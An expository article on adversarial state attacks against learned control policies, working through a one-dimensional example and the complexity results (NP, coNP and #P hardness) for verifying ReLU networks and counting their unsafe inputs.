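# Why the full set of adversarial state attacks on a learned policy cannot be found in general, and what surrogate objectives offer instead

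## Adversarial states, attack sets and the argument for a surrogate

In robotics and control engineering, a policy is the rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is fitted by an algorithm to data or through trial and error in a simulator. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, has produced policies that make simulated robots walk and others that keep a model fighter jet level. Such a policy can work on every ordinary run and still fail when something moves the machine slightly off its usual path. Researchers who study adversarial attacks look for these failures deliberately. They imagine an attacker who picks the most damaging small disturbance, whereas ordinary testing leaves the choice to chance.

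In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) defined the set of all adversarial state attacks on a given policy. They called the search for this set "in general intractable" and searched instead for states that lower a numerical safety score. The conclusions their argument supports depend on exactly what the set contains.

### States, runs and budgets

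A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, such as joint angles, speeds and height. In a continuous state space, each number can take any value in a range, so even a very small region contains infinitely many states. At every step the policy chooses an action, and the environment (the physics, or a simulator of it) produces the next state. One run of the policy is called a rollout, and it produces a trajectory of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where T is the horizon. The designer marks some states as unsafe. For the four-legged robot Ant, one of the test cases in the 2020 work, a state is unsafe if the body's height is 0.26 or less. A trajectory is safe if it contains no unsafe state.

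A perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the attacker's disturbance. Xiong and colleagues measure size by the L-infinity norm, the largest change in any single coordinate, so the states within reach of s fill a box around it. A filter also fixes which coordinates the attacker may change. The cap is needed because an attacker who can put a robot on its back doesn't have to exploit any weakness in the policy. Choosing the cap was harder for the walking robots, which came with no stated limits. For each robot, the team started ε at 0.001 and raised it in steps of 0.0005 until random shifts, 1,000 per policy, had broken every available policy. The team therefore knew that attacks existed for these robots before the main search began.

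With P_ε(s) for the box around s, the two definitions are:

- Att_ε(τ), the attacks on one trajectory τ: all states s′ such that s′ lies in P_ε(s_k) for some k from 0 to T, and running the policy from s′ leads to an unsafe state.
- Adv_ε, the attacks on the policy: the union of Att_ε(τ) over all safe trajectories τ that start from an allowed initial state.

The disturbance happens once, at any point along the run, and the policy then continues undisturbed. An attack therefore amounts to a new starting state, and searching for attacks means searching over starting states near a safe path. The definition does not fix how many steps the policy gets after the shift, and that number can change the answer a good deal. It also treats the outcome as yes or no, although Xiong and colleagues allow policies that choose actions at random, which may fail on some runs and survive on others from the same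 starting state.

### An example in one dimension

Let the state be a single number x, let the next state be 2x + u, and let the policy be u = −clip(2x, −1, 1), where clip limits 2x to the range from −1 to 1. Without control, x doubles at every step, and the policy can offset this by at most 1 per step. States with |x| of 2 or more are unsafe. Starting from 0.9, the five-step run is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, which is safe. The budget is 0.2.

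When x is above 0.5, the push is at its limit and the next state is 2x − 1. Since (2x − 1) − 1 = 2(x − 1), the distance from 1 doubles at each step. A state at exactly 1 therefore stays there, while a state between 0.5 and 1 moves down towards 0. A state x₀ above 1 moves upwards and is at 1 + 2ⁿ(x₀ − 1) after n steps. This is at least 2 when x₀ is at least 1 + 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1.03125 for five steps.

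Around the first state, 0.9, the budget allows values from 0.7 to 1.1, and those in [1.03125, 1.1] fail. Around the second state, 0.8, it allows values only up to 1.0, none of which fail, and the later states are even further from the failing values. So Att is the interval [1.03125, 1.1], whose length of 0.06875 is about 17.2% of the 0.4 allowed around 0.9. If the system may start anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9, Adv also includes the mirror image, [−1.1, −1.03125], and so consists of two separate intervals.

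The set grows with the number of steps the policy gets after the shift:

| Steps after the shift | Attack set around 0.9 | Share of the allowed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | empty | 0% |
| 4 | [1.0625, 1.1] | 9.4% |
| 5 | [1.03125, 1.1] | 17.2% |
| 6 | [1.015625, 1.1] | 21.1% |
| 10 | about [1.00098, 1.1] | 24.8% |
| no limit | above 1, up to 1.1 | 25% |

A tester who stopped after three steps would wrongly call this policy safe at a budget of 0.2. At a budget of 0.1 or less, the policy is safe from this start at any horizon.

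### State shifts and observation attacks

In most research on "state perturbations", the attacker falsifies the observation the policy receives and leaves the true state unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their example is a car that drives into a wall because a faulty GPS signal misreports its position. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "state perturbation attack" in this sense, as do Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. The group behind the 2020 definitions later switched to observation attacks too. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues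 (2022) limit how far the attacker can move each observation from its true value and let the attacker choose which steps to attack.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses clearer names. A state attack changes the state of the environment, which also changes the observation, the reward and what happens next. An observation attack changes only what the policy receives, so it does harm only through the action the policy then picks. State attacks in that paper can occur at every step, whereas the one in Att occurs once. Here, "state shift" means that single displacement.

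In the example, an attacker who only falsifies readings of x needs a budget of 0.53125 to reach an unsafe state within five steps, whereas a single state shift needs 0.13125. If the attacker can falsify each reading by up to 0.2, the attack achieves nothing at 0.9, because the false reading lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and the policy pushes with full force at all of these values. The same happens at 0.8. At 0.6, a false reading of 0.4 reduces the force of the push to 0.8, and the state moves to 0.4 instead of 0.2. The attacker can hold it there but cannot drive it higher. In other systems, falsifying readings may well need the smaller budget, because the attacker can act at every step and, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory.

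Robot benchmarks now test both kinds of disturbance, but with random changes instead of chosen ones. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of its tasks under standard conditions, 76.7% with noise in the images, and 37.2% when the arm started from randomly shifted joint angles. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the policy ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of standard tasks, 90.19% under sensor noise, and 60.77% from shifted starting positions. In a comparison in *ΔWAM* (2026), the policy X-VLA instead did worse under noise, completing 62.7% of tasks against 89.7% from shifted starts. A policy's success under one kind of disturbance is evidently a poor guide to its success under the other. The failures in these figures are unfinished tasks, a broader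 category than unsafe states. Because the disturbances were drawn at random, an attacker who chose the shift could do more damage than the figures show.

### Four tasks that go by one name

"Finding the attacks" can mean at least four things.

*Deciding* means determining whether the attack set contains any states. In the example, a single run from 1.1 (1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6) shows that it does.

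*Finding the worst attack* means finding one member of the set, and which one depends on what "worst" means. The shift to 1.1 does the most damage, carrying the state to 4.2 by the fifth step. The smallest successful shift is to 1.03125, at the opposite end of the interval. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses a third standard, the failure that is most likely under a probability model of the disturbances. If small shifts are more likely than large ones, that failure is also the shift to 1.03125.

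*Measuring* means calculating how much of the allowed region fails. The result is 17.2% if all shifts within the budget are equally likely. If they instead follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at the budget, the chance of failure drops to about 7.5%, though the attack set has not changed.

*Describing* the set means giving all of it in a usable form, which in the example is two endpoints. The other answers follow directly from those endpoints, but a rate of 17.2% is not enough to locate the dangerous states.

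Read literally, the 2020 definition calls for a complete description of the set Adv. The survey by Corso and colleagues names three goals for safety testing: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. It does not include a complete description of the failures among these goals.

### What the full set would be good for

People who want the whole set usually want it for a defence. Xiong and colleagues wanted a detector (a classifier that flags dangerous states while the system runs) and a second policy that takes over when the detector flags one. An arrangement like this, in which an outside component overrides the learned policy, is called a shield. If Adv were known, the detector would need no training, because it could check membership in Adv directly.

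*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer list of uses. A developer could use the number of unsafe inputs to rank two networks that have both failed a yes-or-no test, to steer training towards fewer violations, and to estimate how often a network will err. The developer could also use the inputs themselves in a shield or add them to the training data. In this paper, an unsafe input makes a network give a forbidden output in a single decision. The set of such inputs is simpler than Att, where the failure may come many steps later. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) addresses the corresponding task of describing every safe region, or every unsafe one.

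Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) put a map of this kind to practical use in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 navigation policies on each of two tasks and selected the best five. On the simpler task, steering a particle past obstacles, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a formal check found inputs on which each would hit a wall. A conventional shield removed the collisions but made the system 31 to 40 times slower. It overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions, so almost all the added computing time went to decisions that were already sound. Their method divides the inputs into regions and runs the shield only in those without a proof of safety.

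That map is approximate, which was sufficient. It places some harmless inputs on the shielded side, which adds time but does not reduce safety.

The example also shows that even an exact map doesn't help when no available action can recover the system. Suppose the motor, and not just the policy, is limited to a push of 1. A detector can then correctly flag the state 1.05, but no second policy can save the system, because the hardest possible push still leaves the next state at 1.1. If the motor can push harder, u = −2x brings the state to 0 in one step. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge such unrecoverable states as a limit of their defence.

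### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case for replacing the set with a score runs as follows:

1. Making a policy safe against state shifts requires the full attack set.
2. Nobody can compute that set in general.
3. A numerical score that falls as a run comes closer to danger turns the problem into one that an optimiser can work on.
4. The attacks that the optimiser finds are good enough for the purpose.

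Xiong and colleagues state the middle two. The first and last are implicit in what they set out to find and how they use the results.

Safety work does not strictly require the full set of attacks. One attack is enough to reject a policy, and a proof that the set is empty is enough to approve it. Retraining needs a good supply of examples, a failure rate can be measured without listing every attack, and a shield can work from a region somewhat larger than the set. An exact description of the set would also serve all these purposes.

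The argument depends more on the claim that the search's findings are good enough, meaning that the shielded policies failed less often when attacked again with the same kind of search. The researchers qualify this claim. They say the defence offers no verifiable guarantee of safety, both because of the unrecoverable states and because they trained the detector and the second policy only on attacks the search had already found.

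The 2020 paper asserts intractability in one sentence, with no proof and no reference to one. That sentence does not specify which of the four tasks is hard, or whether the obstacle is computing time or missing information. The closest thing to a reason is in the introduction, which says that the state space is intractably large but also that physical realism greatly reduces what an attacker can do. Size alone would not make the problem intractable, since a few lines of algebra classified all of the infinitely many states in the interval from 0.7 to 1.1.

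The algebra worked because the rule for the next state was known and had a simple form. Xiong and colleagues assume that the tester has no access to the policy's internals or the environment's dynamics, and can only run the system and observe it. Unless the tester knows something more about how the system behaves, no finite number of runs can then rule out a failure between the states already tried, even with unlimited computing power. A tester who has the network's weights and an exact model of the environment avoids this problem but faces a separate one, the amount of computation required, for which there are formal hardness proofs.

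## Why deciding whether one attack exists is hard

The hardness proofs apply even to a single policy decision, when the environment's response is ignored. A tester has the network's weights, a box of inputs around the current observation, and a rule for which outputs count as bad. The tester wants to know whether any input in the box produces a bad output, which would make it a one-step observation attack.

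Most of the proofs concern ReLU networks. A ReLU unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy in the one-dimensional example is a network of two such units, because clip(2x, −1, 1) equals ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1.

At a state of 0.6, a false reading of 0.4 weakened the push. To find this attack, a tester with a budget of 0.2 checks whether any reading from 0.4 to 0.8 makes the policy push with less than full force. The first unit is on (its total is positive) over the whole range. The second switches on at 0.5, so the tester has two cases to check. From 0.5 to 0.8, both units are on and the force stays at its full value of 1. From 0.4 up to 0.5, only the first unit is on and the force is twice the reading, which is less than 1, so an attack exists.

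Within each case the policy is a linear function, so linear programming, a fast and standard technique, can find its highest or lowest value. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2ⁿ for a network with n units because each unit can be on or off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

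A clever method might still skip nearly all of them. The argument that no method can always do so comes from complexity theory.

### Why an attack is easier to prove than its absence

Complexity theorists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard.

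The standard example is 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. If one does, that assignment is the proof. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly translate any other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

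Deciding whether an attack exists is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed attack by running the network on it. Deciding whether the policy is safe on a given box is the same problem with yes and no swapped, so it is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A program that always settles one question settles the other in the same time, so neither is easier to decide. However, an attack is a short proof that the policy is unsafe, while nobody knows a form of safety proof that is always short, and most theorists expect that none exists.

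Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that it is coNP-complete to check whether a ReLU network gives the same classification everywhere in a box of the kind Xiong and colleagues use. Wurm's argument that every violation has a short proof requires the attack budget to be a set of linear constraints, so it works for boxes and for budgets on the sum of the changes, but not for Euclidean distance.

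Katz and colleagues originally claimed that finding an attack is NP-complete. They translated 3-SAT into a network with one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true, and used ReLU units to evaluate the clauses. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in both halves of the proof. To place the problem in NP, Katz and colleagues used the attack itself as the short proof, but did not show that it has a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which units are on and which are off. Given that list, a linear program finds a matching input or shows that there is none. If there is one, a known result about linear programs guarantees a matching input with few enough digits.

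The other gap concerns inputs between 0 and 1, which a network accepts even though they have no meaning in logic. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude them by requiring that, for a small number ε, the sum ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and ε. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so 0.5 passes the check. A later version of the Reluplex paper fixed this gap. Sälzer and Lange, who give another fix, saw no reason to doubt the result itself.

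### Turning a formula into a network

A newer translation, in Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), needs no such check because a point with inputs between 0 and 1 never does better than the nearest corner of the box, where every input is exactly 0 or 1. Each variable becomes a network input, and each clause becomes four ReLU units.

A literal is a variable x or its negation, and its value ℓ is x or 1 − x, respectively. For each of a clause's three literals, one unit computes ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), which has weight 2/3 in the output. A fourth unit computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and has weight −1. The network's output is the sum of these weighted terms over all clauses.

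For the single clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the output at four inputs is:

| Input | Three literal units, weighted | Fourth unit, weighted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

A clause contributes 0 if it is false and 1/3 if it is true, however many of its literals are true. The fourth unit removes the surplus when more than one literal is true. It also makes the undecided input, where every variable is one half, worse than either answer.

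To see why rounding to a corner never lowers the output, let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. A weighted literal unit contributes (ℓ − δ)/3. If ℓ is below one half, δ equals ℓ and the contribution is 0. If ℓ is above one half, δ is 1 − ℓ and the contribution is (2ℓ − 1)/3. The fourth unit caps the ℓ part of the sum, L, at 1/3, so each clause contributes the smaller of L and 1/3, minus one third of the sum of its three δ's.

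Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with one half going up, cannot lower the total, because it cannot lower any clause's contribution. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, and the cap kept it from contributing more before. If it is false after rounding, each of its literals had a value equal to its δ before rounding. The clause then gained at most L and lost exactly L, so it contributed at most 0, and after rounding it contributes 0.

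The highest output over the whole box is therefore (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It equals m/3 if the formula has a solution and is at most (m − 1)/3 if it has none. If a tester sets the alarm threshold between these values, some input produces an output above it exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method that correctly decided whether such an input exists for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

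Two of Soltanalian's test networks show how similar a safe network and an unsafe one may be. Three variables allow eight clauses that differ only in which variables are negated, and every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false. The network for all eight has a highest output of 7/3. Replacing (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) with a second copy of one of the other clauses raises the highest output to 8/3, because setting every variable to false then makes all eight clauses true. Both networks have 32 units. With a threshold of 2.5, the first is safe and the second has an attack at (0, 0, 0). Checking all eight corners is enough to decide whether an attack exists here, but a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ corners.

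### Shallow networks and small budgets

The problem can be hard without a deep network or a large region of inputs. Soltanalian's network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units and one output number. Each hidden unit takes at most three inputs, and there are four hidden units per clause, plus one that is always off.

A small budget doesn't help in the worst case either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking safety is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This holds for any threshold and any input region that contains a ball, however small. They describe the one-layer, one-output case as previously open, although Sälzer and Lange had claimed hardness for it two years earlier.

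The proof starts from a graph, a set of points with links between some of them, where each link has a positive or negative weight. It is NP-complete to decide whether the points can be split into two groups so that the links between the groups have a positive total weight. The corresponding network has one input per point and outputs the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all links, where w is the link's weight and xᵢ and xⱼ are the inputs for the two points it connects. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value.

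Suppose three points are linked, with weight 1 from A to B and from B to C, and weight −3 from A to C. Putting B in its own group cuts the two positive links. The input (0, 1, 0) encodes this grouping, and the network's output there is 2. Dividing all the inputs by 100 divides the output by 100 without changing its sign, so the output at (0, 0.01, 0) is 0.02, which is still above a threshold of 0. Therefore, if a network of this kind has an attack around (0, 0, 0) at one budget, it has one at every budget.

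This works because every unit switches on or off exactly at the centre of the box. By contrast, the second unit of the one-dimensional policy switches at 0.5, so around 0.6 any budget below 0.1 keeps both units on and leaves only one case to check. A smaller budget makes a check easier when it keeps more units from switching within the box, which it never does in the graph network.

### Approximate answers

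A tester might settle for an estimate of the smallest successful attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a limit on how good such an estimate can be. They measured an attack by the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs (the L1 norm). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest attack, where n is the number of units. The result concerns large n; for scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2.

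Weng and colleagues base their proof on the set-cover problem. In one version of that problem, a planner has a choice of radio masts, each reaching certain villages, and wants to reach every village with as few masts as possible. The network has an input for each mast, 0 for off and 1 for on, and a hidden unit for each village that checks whether some mast reaching it is on. The output turns positive only when every village has a signal. If all masts start off, the smallest attack switches on the smallest set that reaches every village, and the size of the attack is the number of masts in that set. Earlier work had shown that no fast method can always come within a factor of about ln n of that number, unless P = NP. To handle inputs between 0 and 1, the proof counts a mast as on only when its input is very close to 1.

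The mast construction depends on the choice of norm. If the budget caps the largest single change, as in the boxes of Xiong and colleagues, switching on every mast uses no more of the budget than switching on one, so the construction no longer proves hardness. The graph network covers this case, though more crudely. It has an attack either at every budget or at none, so even a very rough estimate of the size of its smallest attack would show whether an attack exists, which is an NP-complete question.

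Estimating a network's highest output, instead of the size of an attack, is similarly hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum within any multiplicative factor. The graph network shows why. Its output at the centre is 0, so its highest output over a box is either 0 or positive, and an estimate that is correct to within any factor has to distinguish these two cases.

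Some networks allow good partial results even though deciding whether an attack exists is hard. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so random corner inputs to Soltanalian's network reach, on average, 7/8 of the output that a full solution would give. This does not establish whether any input passes the threshold.

### Noise on the weights

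Perhaps the hard networks depend on weights that line up exactly, so that the slightest imprecision would make them easy. There is a precedent in the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, which is slow on certain specially built problems but fast in practice. In 2004 Spielman and Teng explained its speed in practice using smoothed analysis. They let an opponent choose the worst problem, added a little random noise to its numbers, and averaged the running time over the noise.

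Soltanalian applied the same test to network verification. The opponent chooses a network whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives its own random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The model also rounds the results to a fixed number of binary digits and cuts off anything beyond ±2. The threshold and the box of inputs, which runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, stay unchanged.

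Even so, no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time for every network the opponent might choose, unless BPP contains NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Theorists do not expect it to contain all of NP, but they have not proved this either.

Ordinary 3-SAT would not be enough for the proof, because the best assignment to an unsatisfiable formula may leave only one clause false. The highest output is then 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula, however large the network, while the errors in the weights add up as the network grows. Soltanalian therefore relies on a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001. The theorem implies that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With m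 clauses, the highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but the proof's bounds keep the average shift in the output to at most about 0.009m, a little over half the margin. The chance that the noise changes the answer between safe and unsafe is at most e^(−m/8). This bound is below 0.04% for the formulas in the proof, which have at least 64 clauses, and it shrinks as the formula grows. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve the original formulas quickly with high probability.

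Soltanalian also measured how much the argument depends on the wide margin, using networks of up to 128 copies of the eight-clause blocks. When every block had a false clause, the noise level at which the proof's bound protected the answer in half of the trials stayed near 0.0011 at every size. When only one block had a false clause, that level fell from about 0.00115 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128. So the argument covers networks whose two possible answers lie far apart, but it gives little protection to a large network whose answer depends on a single clause.

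The noise in the theorem is small, around a thousandth of the larger weights or less. Soltanalian calls the figure conservative, so hardness may well persist at somewhat higher levels, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that holds for every network, so most noisy networks could still be easy.

### Trained policies and easy cases

For a single decision, these results support Xiong and colleagues' phrase "in general intractable" if "in general" means "for every possible network" and P differs from NP. Describing all the attacks is at least as hard, since a full description would also show whether any attack exists. The results don't show that the policies Xiong and colleagues attacked were hard to check, because the proofs use networks built to encode a formula, a graph or a set-cover problem. Training produces networks in a very different way,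 and Soltanalian says that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks.

Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks despite the 10⁹⁰ combinations, including that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their verifier could ignore or discard many of the units during the search. But according to Weng and colleagues, checking a single input to a network of this size could take a few hours, and the same method was infeasible even for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

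Approximation has also worked better in practice than the theoretical limit suggests. The 2018 paper that proved the ln n limit introduced fast methods for calculating a budget within which no attack exists. On small networks, where the exact answer could be computed, the smallest real attack was two to three times as large as that safe budget, and the new methods were more than 10,000 times faster than the exact one. The theorem limits what a method can guarantee on every network, so a method can still do better on particular networks.

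Soltanalian cites the 2025 results of the international competition for neural-network verifiers and describes continuing progress, with difficulty varying substantially between benchmarks. That variation fits the view that a network's structure matters as well as its size. Developers still can't use these results to determine in advance whether a particular policy will be easy to check.

Some classes of network can always be checked in polynomial time. Wurm shows this for networks that have no ReLU units and compute only weighted sums. Sälzer and Lange show it for networks in which the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, however many plain weighted sums surround them. For a given box, the difficulty depends on how many units can be on at some points inside it and off at others. With 10 such units there are at most 1,024 cases to check, and with 40 there are at most about a trillion.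 A trained policy with thousands of units may therefore be easy to check at a small budget and practically impossible to check at a larger one.

The problem is also easier when the network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, each unit switches on or off across a straight line in the plane. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of on and off can occur. With five inputs the limit is about 2.4 million, which is still manageable. In general, for a fixed number of inputs d and hidden layers h, a method that goes through all the regions takes time proportional to about n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem, where n is the number of units per layer (Froese and colleagues, 2025).

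The exponent soon becomes a problem. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers averaging 50 units, which gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far below 10⁹⁰ but still out of reach, so the success of Katz and colleagues must have come from features of those networks that neither count captures. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can improve much on the exponent for every network. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Having few inputs also stops helping once the number of layers can grow, since Froese and colleagues show that the problem is then NP-hard even for networks with a single input. A policy that runs for many steps acts much like such a network, with one more copy of itself stacked on at each step.

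## Counting and mapping the whole attack set

Describing the whole attack set is probably much harder than deciding whether any attack exists, because a search for one attack can stop at its first success, while a complete description has to account for every point in the box. The results below again mostly concern a single decision.

### From deciding to counting

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to count the short proofs that the answer is "yes". #3-SAT, the counting version of 3-SAT, is the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. It is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

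Counting the inputs with some property can be hard even when it is trivial to tell whether any exist. Suppose an alarm goes off when an input meets every condition on at least one line of a list, where a line might be "x₁ is true and x₂ is false". Some input sets off the alarm if at least one line doesn't contradict itself, which is easy to check. Counting the inputs that set it off is #P-complete, because an input can match several lines and adding up the matches for each line would count it more than once.

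Marzari and colleagues defined #DNN-Verification as the problem of counting the inputs in a given box for which a network produces a forbidden output. They proved it #P-complete by reusing Katz and colleagues' translation from 3-SAT. Each clause becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of its three literal values, and the network adds up the results. With n clauses, the output is n exactly when every clause is true. If n is the forbidden output, the number of inputs that produce it therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments. For the single clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), both numbers are 7 out of 8.

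The proof assumes that every input is 0 or 1. On a finer grid the pairing no longer holds, because (0.5, 0.5, 0) also gives S = 1 and an output of 1.

Passing each input through a steep step repairs the argument and extends it to volumes. Two ReLU units can replace an input x with K(x − 1/2) + 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1. If K is huge, nearly every value below 1/2 becomes 0 and nearly every value above it becomes 1. With v variables, each satisfying assignment corresponds to a sub-box holding a fraction 1/2ᵛ of the volume. A K with a manageable number of digits is large enough to ensure that the ambiguous inputs fill less than half the volume of one sub-box. Multiplying the violating fraction of the volume by 2ᵛ and rounding then gives the number of satisfying assignments, so measuring the volume exactly is as hard as counting them.

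"Counting" a continuous set can mean measuring its volume or counting points on a grid, which can in principle be as fine as the computer's number format allows. The choice matters when the grid is coarse. In the one-dimensional example, the states from 1.03125 to 1.1 make up 17.2% of the allowed interval by length. On a grid with steps of 0.1, one of the five points fails (20%), and with steps of 0.01, 7 of the 41 points fail (17.1%).

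### Why a list can be too long to write

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* uses the name AllDNN-Verification for the problem of finding the set itself. An exact list of grid points also gives their count, so producing the list is #P-hard too.

The length of the list is a separate obstacle. A network with d inputs between 0 and 1 can compute the sum of |xᵢ − 1/2| over all inputs with only two ReLU units per input. Its output reaches the maximum, d/2, only at the corners of the input box. If outputs above d/2 − 0.1 are forbidden, the violating inputs form a small separate piece at every corner. With 20 inputs and 40 units, there are 1,048,576 pieces. Each further input doubles the number, so even a proof that P = NP would not make an explicit list feasible.

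Counting is easy in this case because all the pieces have the same simple shape. Together they fill about 4 × 10⁻³³ of the box's volume. One sentence describes them all, so a set that would take a very long list to write out may still have a short description. Methods that work on arbitrary networks can't rely on finding such a description.

### The exact algorithm

Marzari and colleagues' exact counter uses a yes-or-no verifier as a subroutine and works as follows:

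1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violation. If it doesn't, the whole box is safe.
2. If it does, ask whether the box also contains a safe point. If it doesn't, the whole box is unsafe, and its size goes into the total.
3. If the box contains both, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

The one-dimensional example illustrates the procedure, assuming a verifier for the five-step run. The interval from 0.7 to 1.1 contains both safe and unsafe states, so the algorithm cuts it at 0.9. The lower half is safe. The algorithm cuts the upper half at 1.0, then cuts whichever piece is still mixed at 1.05, 1.025, 1.0375 and 1.03125. After six cuts and 22 verifier queries, three unsafe pieces remain, with lengths of 0.05, 0.0125 and 0.00625. Their total length is 0.06875, which is correct.

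The algorithm finished only because the edge of the attack set happens to lie at exactly 53/64 of the interval. With a budget of 0.19 instead of 0.2, repeated halving would never reach the edge at 1.03125 exactly, and the algorithm would need a grid to determine when to stop. In several dimensions the edge is usually slanted, so boxes fit it poorly and the number of cuts grows quickly.

Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, where a negative output violates the rule. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The counter finds violations at 8,951 of them, a rate of 87.7%. An ordinary verifier would have stopped after reporting one violation, such as (1, 0), where the output is −5.

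Exact counting soon became impractical as networks grew. It took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. For networks with the same hidden layers but five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

The group also tried the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. They tested the rule that, for a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest. The exact counter hit the 24-hour limit on all 34 networks they tried. But a yes-or-no verifier needed only about 8 seconds to find a violation in network 2_7, and 74 seconds to prove that network 3_3 has none.

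### Estimating the count

For such cases Marzari and colleagues offer CountingProVe, a randomised method that bounds the violation rate. It samples violations, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s such cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, which the method scales up to the original box.

The scaling is right on average because each violation has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of remaining after all the cuts, however unevenly the cuts split the points. A single run can still come out too high, so the method multiplies each result by 2^(−β), for a small β, and keeps the lowest of t runs. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can exceed its average by a given factor. Here it means that each reduced result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest is too high only if all t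 are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt), or 0.8% with β = 0.02 and t = 350. Counting safe points in the same way gives an upper bound on the true rate.

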